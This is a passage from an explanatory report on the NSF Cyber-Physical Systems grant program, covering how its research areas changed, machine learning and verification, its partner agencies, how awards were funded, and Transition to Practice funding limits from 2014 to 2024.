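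The CPS program now includes a Smart and Connected Communities track, which funds research carried out with cities and towns, according to the CPS Virtual Organization's *NSF Solicitation Seeks Proposals to Advance Future Cyber-Physical Systems Research*. NSF previously ran Smart and Connected Communities as a separate program. If NSF counts both kinds of grants under CPS, the total could rise after 2025 without any increase in funding for the research that CPS supported before. A fair comparison with earlier years would have to leave out the community grants or add the old communities program to the earlier totals.

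## Research priorities, partner agencies and Transition to Practice

NSF opened the CPS program with three broad research themes. By 2018 it had replaced them with a list of core research areas, which included machine learning by 2021. Five other federal agencies joined the program between 2014 and 2016, and three were still taking part in 2024. From 2014, NSF also offered teams extra Transition to Practice funding to develop their results for real use.

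### From themes to core research areas

The themes of 2009 to 2011 roughly followed the steps of building a system. They went from theory (Foundations) to ways to design and check a system (Methods and Tools), and then to the hardware and software needed to run it (Components, Run-time Substrates, and Systems).

In 2012 NSF replaced these themes with the Science, Technology and Engineering of cyber-physical systems, and a proposal still had to address at least one. As NSF described them in 2014, Science covered theories that treat computing and physical behavior together. Technology covered design and verification tools and building blocks such as operating systems, which included much of two older themes. Engineering covered the design of whole systems, including ways to keep a system certified as it changes. Without such methods, a company that updates one part of a car's software might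 have to certify the whole car again.

In 2014 NSF also listed questions about system design, verification, real-time control and manufacturing. It asked, for example, how engineers could greatly reduce the number of situations they have to test without making a system less safe.

A year later, NSF added smart cities and the Internet of Things, the growing number of sensors and other devices connected to the internet. It expected tens of billions of these devices and wanted control algorithms that could act on their data.

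NSF also relaxed the program's stated goal that year. In 2014 it had wanted the science needed to build systems on which people "can depend with high confidence". In 2015 it wrote that only some systems might need high-confidence or provable behavior. It did not explain the change, but the new wording suited the wider range of devices, because a connected streetlight does not need the same proof of safety as a car's brakes.

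In 2016 NSF broadened smart cities into "Smart & Connected Communities" and asked how far lessons from cities would apply in rural areas. It also added an emphasis on security and privacy and another on autonomy. The privacy questions included how to protect people when a source outside the system, such as a security camera, could identify them.

NSF removed connected communities and autonomy from the CPS program's list of emphases in 2017 because it had opened a separate program for each. Both remained areas of interest for CPS, so researchers could still propose work on them. In 2018, NSF named autonomy a core research area.

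That year NSF also stopped requiring proposals to address Science, Technology or Engineering. Teams instead had to focus on at least one core area from a list that included control, networking, privacy, safety, security and verification. The new list described the research more precisely, but it makes comparisons with earlier years difficult because a project on verification, for example, could have come under any of the three older headings.

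NSF brought back connected communities in 2019 as one of several suggested challenges. It required these projects to advance CPS research as well as help a community, and encouraged teams to run a pilot with local partners. NSF had dropped the list of challenges by 2021, but brought communities back in 2025 as a separate track within the program.

### Systems that learn

Machine learning made the program's original problem, verifying controllers, harder to solve. To verify a controller, engineers often model the machine mathematically, specify what it must never do, and try to prove that the controller will obey that limit. A controller trained on data may contain no rules that a person can read and check. If it keeps learning in use, its behavior can change after engineers have checked it.

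In 2014 and 2015, NSF asked how systems could use large amounts of data for real-time control and sought engineering principles for systems that adapt. In 2017, it asked how to combine verification during design with verification while a system is running. Checks on a running system can catch behavior that its designers did not foresee, but they must work quickly enough to prevent harm.

In 2018 NSF asked what high confidence and verification mean for "autonomous systems that learn from their experiences", and how to reconcile machine learning with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has certain properties. It also asked about systems that are hard to model. NSF gave medicine as an example, since a patient's condition can change unpredictably and doctors can measure only part of it.

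NSF repeated the question about learning and verification in 2019. By 2021 it had added machine learning, including "real-time learning for control", to the core research areas. It also encouraged methods that combine learning from data with models of the system. NSF kept this language in 2024 and asked the verification question again in almost the same words as in 2018. The repetition suggests that NSF still considered the problem open, though it does not show how much progress researchers had made.

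Safety and verification were separate items on the same list of core areas. Under the 2021 rules, a team could therefore propose new research on learning for control without studying how to prove the controller safe. The team still had to explain how it would test its ideas and measure success.

In 2023 NSF opened a separate program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with the funder Open Philanthropy, and made safety the central aim of every project. The program covered learning systems with or without physical machinery. A CPS project must involve a physical system, but its main goal can be something other than safety.

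### The joint call with Intel

In 2014, two years before security became an emphasis of the main program, NSF and Intel Labs issued a separate joint call (NSF 14-571) for work on protecting cyber-physical systems. According to CPS-VO's *NEW NSF CPS/SaTC INITIATIVE (SOLICITATION)* (2014), they wanted the larger projects to consider human behavior, policy and economics as well as technology.

The call used two of the main program's category names but set a much higher budget for one of them, Synergy. NSF and Intel would jointly fund each Synergy project at up to $1 million a year for three years. The $3 million maximum was three times the main competition's limit for Synergy projects, so award records from this period may include Synergy grants well above the usual limit.

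NSF alone would fund Breakthrough projects, at up to $500,000 over three years, as in the main program. Each project needed at least two principal investigators, together representing both cybersecurity and CPS research.

NSF also planned a five-day workshop, called an Ideas Lab, near Washington in August 2014. Researchers had to submit a preliminary proposal by July 29 to take part. Full proposals were due on October 28, and CPS-VO noted that teams could apply without attending the workshop.

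### Partner agencies

Before 2014, NSF worked with other agencies less formally. In its *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) Program Solicitation* (NSF 13-502), NSF planned to announce joint opportunities as they arose, in separate letters to researchers. Marzullo, who headed NSF's division for computer and network systems, described the 2014 solicitation as the first for CPS issued jointly by several agencies (*NSF Expands Cyber-Physical Systems Program to Include DHS, DOT*, 2014).

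| Partner | Joined | Status by 2024 | Main interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | 2014 | Taking part | Protection against attacks and faults |
| Department of Transportation | 2014 | Taking part | Highways and connected vehicles |
| NASA | 2015 | Last listed in 2017 | Autonomous aircraft and air traffic |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 2015 | No longer taking part | Medical devices and patient care |
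| Department of Agriculture | 2016 | Taking part | Farm data, indoor farming and rural communities |

The partner agencies brought practical problems that could change the research. The Federal Highway Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, wanted technology that could operate for 30 years or more and work with older equipment. The average private car was more than 10 years old, so a system that worked only with new vehicles would exclude much of the traffic.

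NASA's interests were mainly in aviation, but in 2017 its Johnson Space Center also asked for a robot that could dissect rodents on the International Space Station. Operators on the ground would control it despite a time delay and occasional loss of signal. NASA estimated that such a system could save up to 40% of the crew's time.

In 2014 Homeland Security named transportation, emergency response, energy and healthcare as especially relevant. By 2018 it had replaced that list with vehicles, emergency response and building automation, and by 2021 it was concentrating on industrial control systems.

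Until 2019, NIH expected to fund both Small and Medium projects, but in the 2021 solicitation it named only Medium ones. By 2024 NIH had left the program, and NSF's new limit on medical proposals made Medium medical projects ineligible.

In 2019 NSF also made an arrangement with the German Research Foundation, Germany's main public funder of university research, that let American and German teams work together on networked cyber-physical systems. The American team would apply for a Medium grant, and each agency would pay its own country's researchers. NSF no longer listed the arrangement in 2021.

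### Who chose and paid for an award

NSF's panels reviewed all proposals, including those intended for another agency. Staff from the partner agencies worked with NSF on the panels. If the reviewers and program officers supported a proposal, the agencies decided which of them would fund it.

Applicants could request a particular agency only if they had already spoken to a program officer there and received permission. Otherwise, every partner could consider the proposal. A researcher with an idea for safer highways could never assume that the Department of Transportation would fund it.

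NSF made the awards for the Departments of Homeland Security and Transportation, while NASA put the proposals it chose through its own procurement process. The Department of Agriculture made its own grants and limited indirect costs, such as university administration and buildings, to 30% of the total.

NIH had the longest process. In 2015 NSF said that NIH would score proposals on its own scale of 1 to 9, without considering their broader benefits to society. Successful applicants then had to resubmit the proposal in NIH's format, but could not raise the budget or change the science. The advisory councils of the institutes involved then did a second review, and the institutes made the final decision, so a favorable review by an NSF panel did not guarantee NIH funding.

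NSF's award records may therefore leave out CPS projects funded by NASA and NIH, as well as those funded by Agriculture.

### Transition to Practice

Transition to Practice (TTP) funded the work needed to bring research results into use outside the laboratory. For example, a team whose new method of controlling traffic lights worked in simulation might want to try it with a city's existing equipment. From 2014, teams could request this funding in their original proposals.

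NSF allowed projects making the extra request to exceed the normal ceiling for their category. The table compares the 2014 and 2019 limits for projects already requesting the maximum for their research.

| Year | Category | Research ceiling | Maximum for TTP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Breakthrough | $500,000 | $167,000 | $667,000 |
| 2014 | Synergy | $1 million | $400,000 | $1.4 million |
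| 2014 | Frontier | $7 million | $1 million | $8 million |
| 2019 | Small | $500,000 | $166,667 | $666,667 |
| 2019 | Medium | $1.2 million | $400,000 | $1.6 million |
| 2019 | Frontier | $7 million | $400,000 | $7.4 million |

Applicants had to describe any Transition to Practice work, including its budget, in a separate supplement of up to five pages, and could not put any of it in the main project description. This let NSF judge separately whether the research and the plan for practical use were worth funding.

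Any software developed under the Transition to Practice option had to carry a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open-source software. Others could then use and modify it. NSF did not apply this rule to CPS projects without the option. The rule could help results spread, but it may have discouraged companies that wanted exclusive rights to the software.

Reviewers considered whether the planned system met a real need, was feasible and could work with other equipment, and what effect it would have where people used it. They also judged whether the extra budget was appropriate. The team needed milestones for demonstrating a working system in its intended setting, measures of success, and a list of the steps from prototype to regular use.

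NSF already required projects lasting more than three years to experiment on an actual cyber-physical system. Transition to Practice (TTP) work had to go beyond those experiments. In 2015 NSF clarified that this practical work could begin during the research, for instance with early tests or more realistic simulations. It also told reviewers to consider possible partnerships with the companies or government bodies that would operate the system.

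In 2019 NSF limited Transition to Practice funding to one-third of the research award or $400,000, whichever was less. For Frontier projects, this was 60% below the 2014 maximum. The limit was the same for a $7 million project as for a $1.2 million one, even though the larger project's results might be more expensive to put into use.

The one-third rule also lowered the limit on smaller requests. In 2014 a $300,000 Breakthrough project could have asked for up to $167,000 more, while in 2019 a Small project with the same research budget could ask for only $100,000 more.

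NSF told teams to include "TTP Option" in their proposal titles, which makes these projects easier to find in award records. Teams added the label when they applied, so it does not prove that NSF funded the option. Under the 2019 rules, they left the TTP costs out of the main budget and added them only if NSF decided to fund that part. Confirming that NSF funded the option therefore requires checking the award's budget or later changes to the grant.

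It would also be difficult to judge the TTP option as a whole from the teams' own results, because NSF asked each team to choose measures suited to its system. One team might report how many hospitals used its software, and another how reliably its prototype worked on a highway. An evaluation would need a common measure and a comparison with similar projects that received no TTP money, since companies might have adopted some of the results anyway.

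In 2024, NSF ended the Transition to Practice (TTP) option for new proposals but still allowed teams with existing grants to apply for TTP supplements. It gave no reason in its list of revisions. Reviewers can now see early results before deciding whether to fund practical use, whereas teams previously had to plan for results they did not yet have. But teams can no longer secure research and transition funding together at the start, which may make it harder to get a firm commitment from a company or city to test the system.
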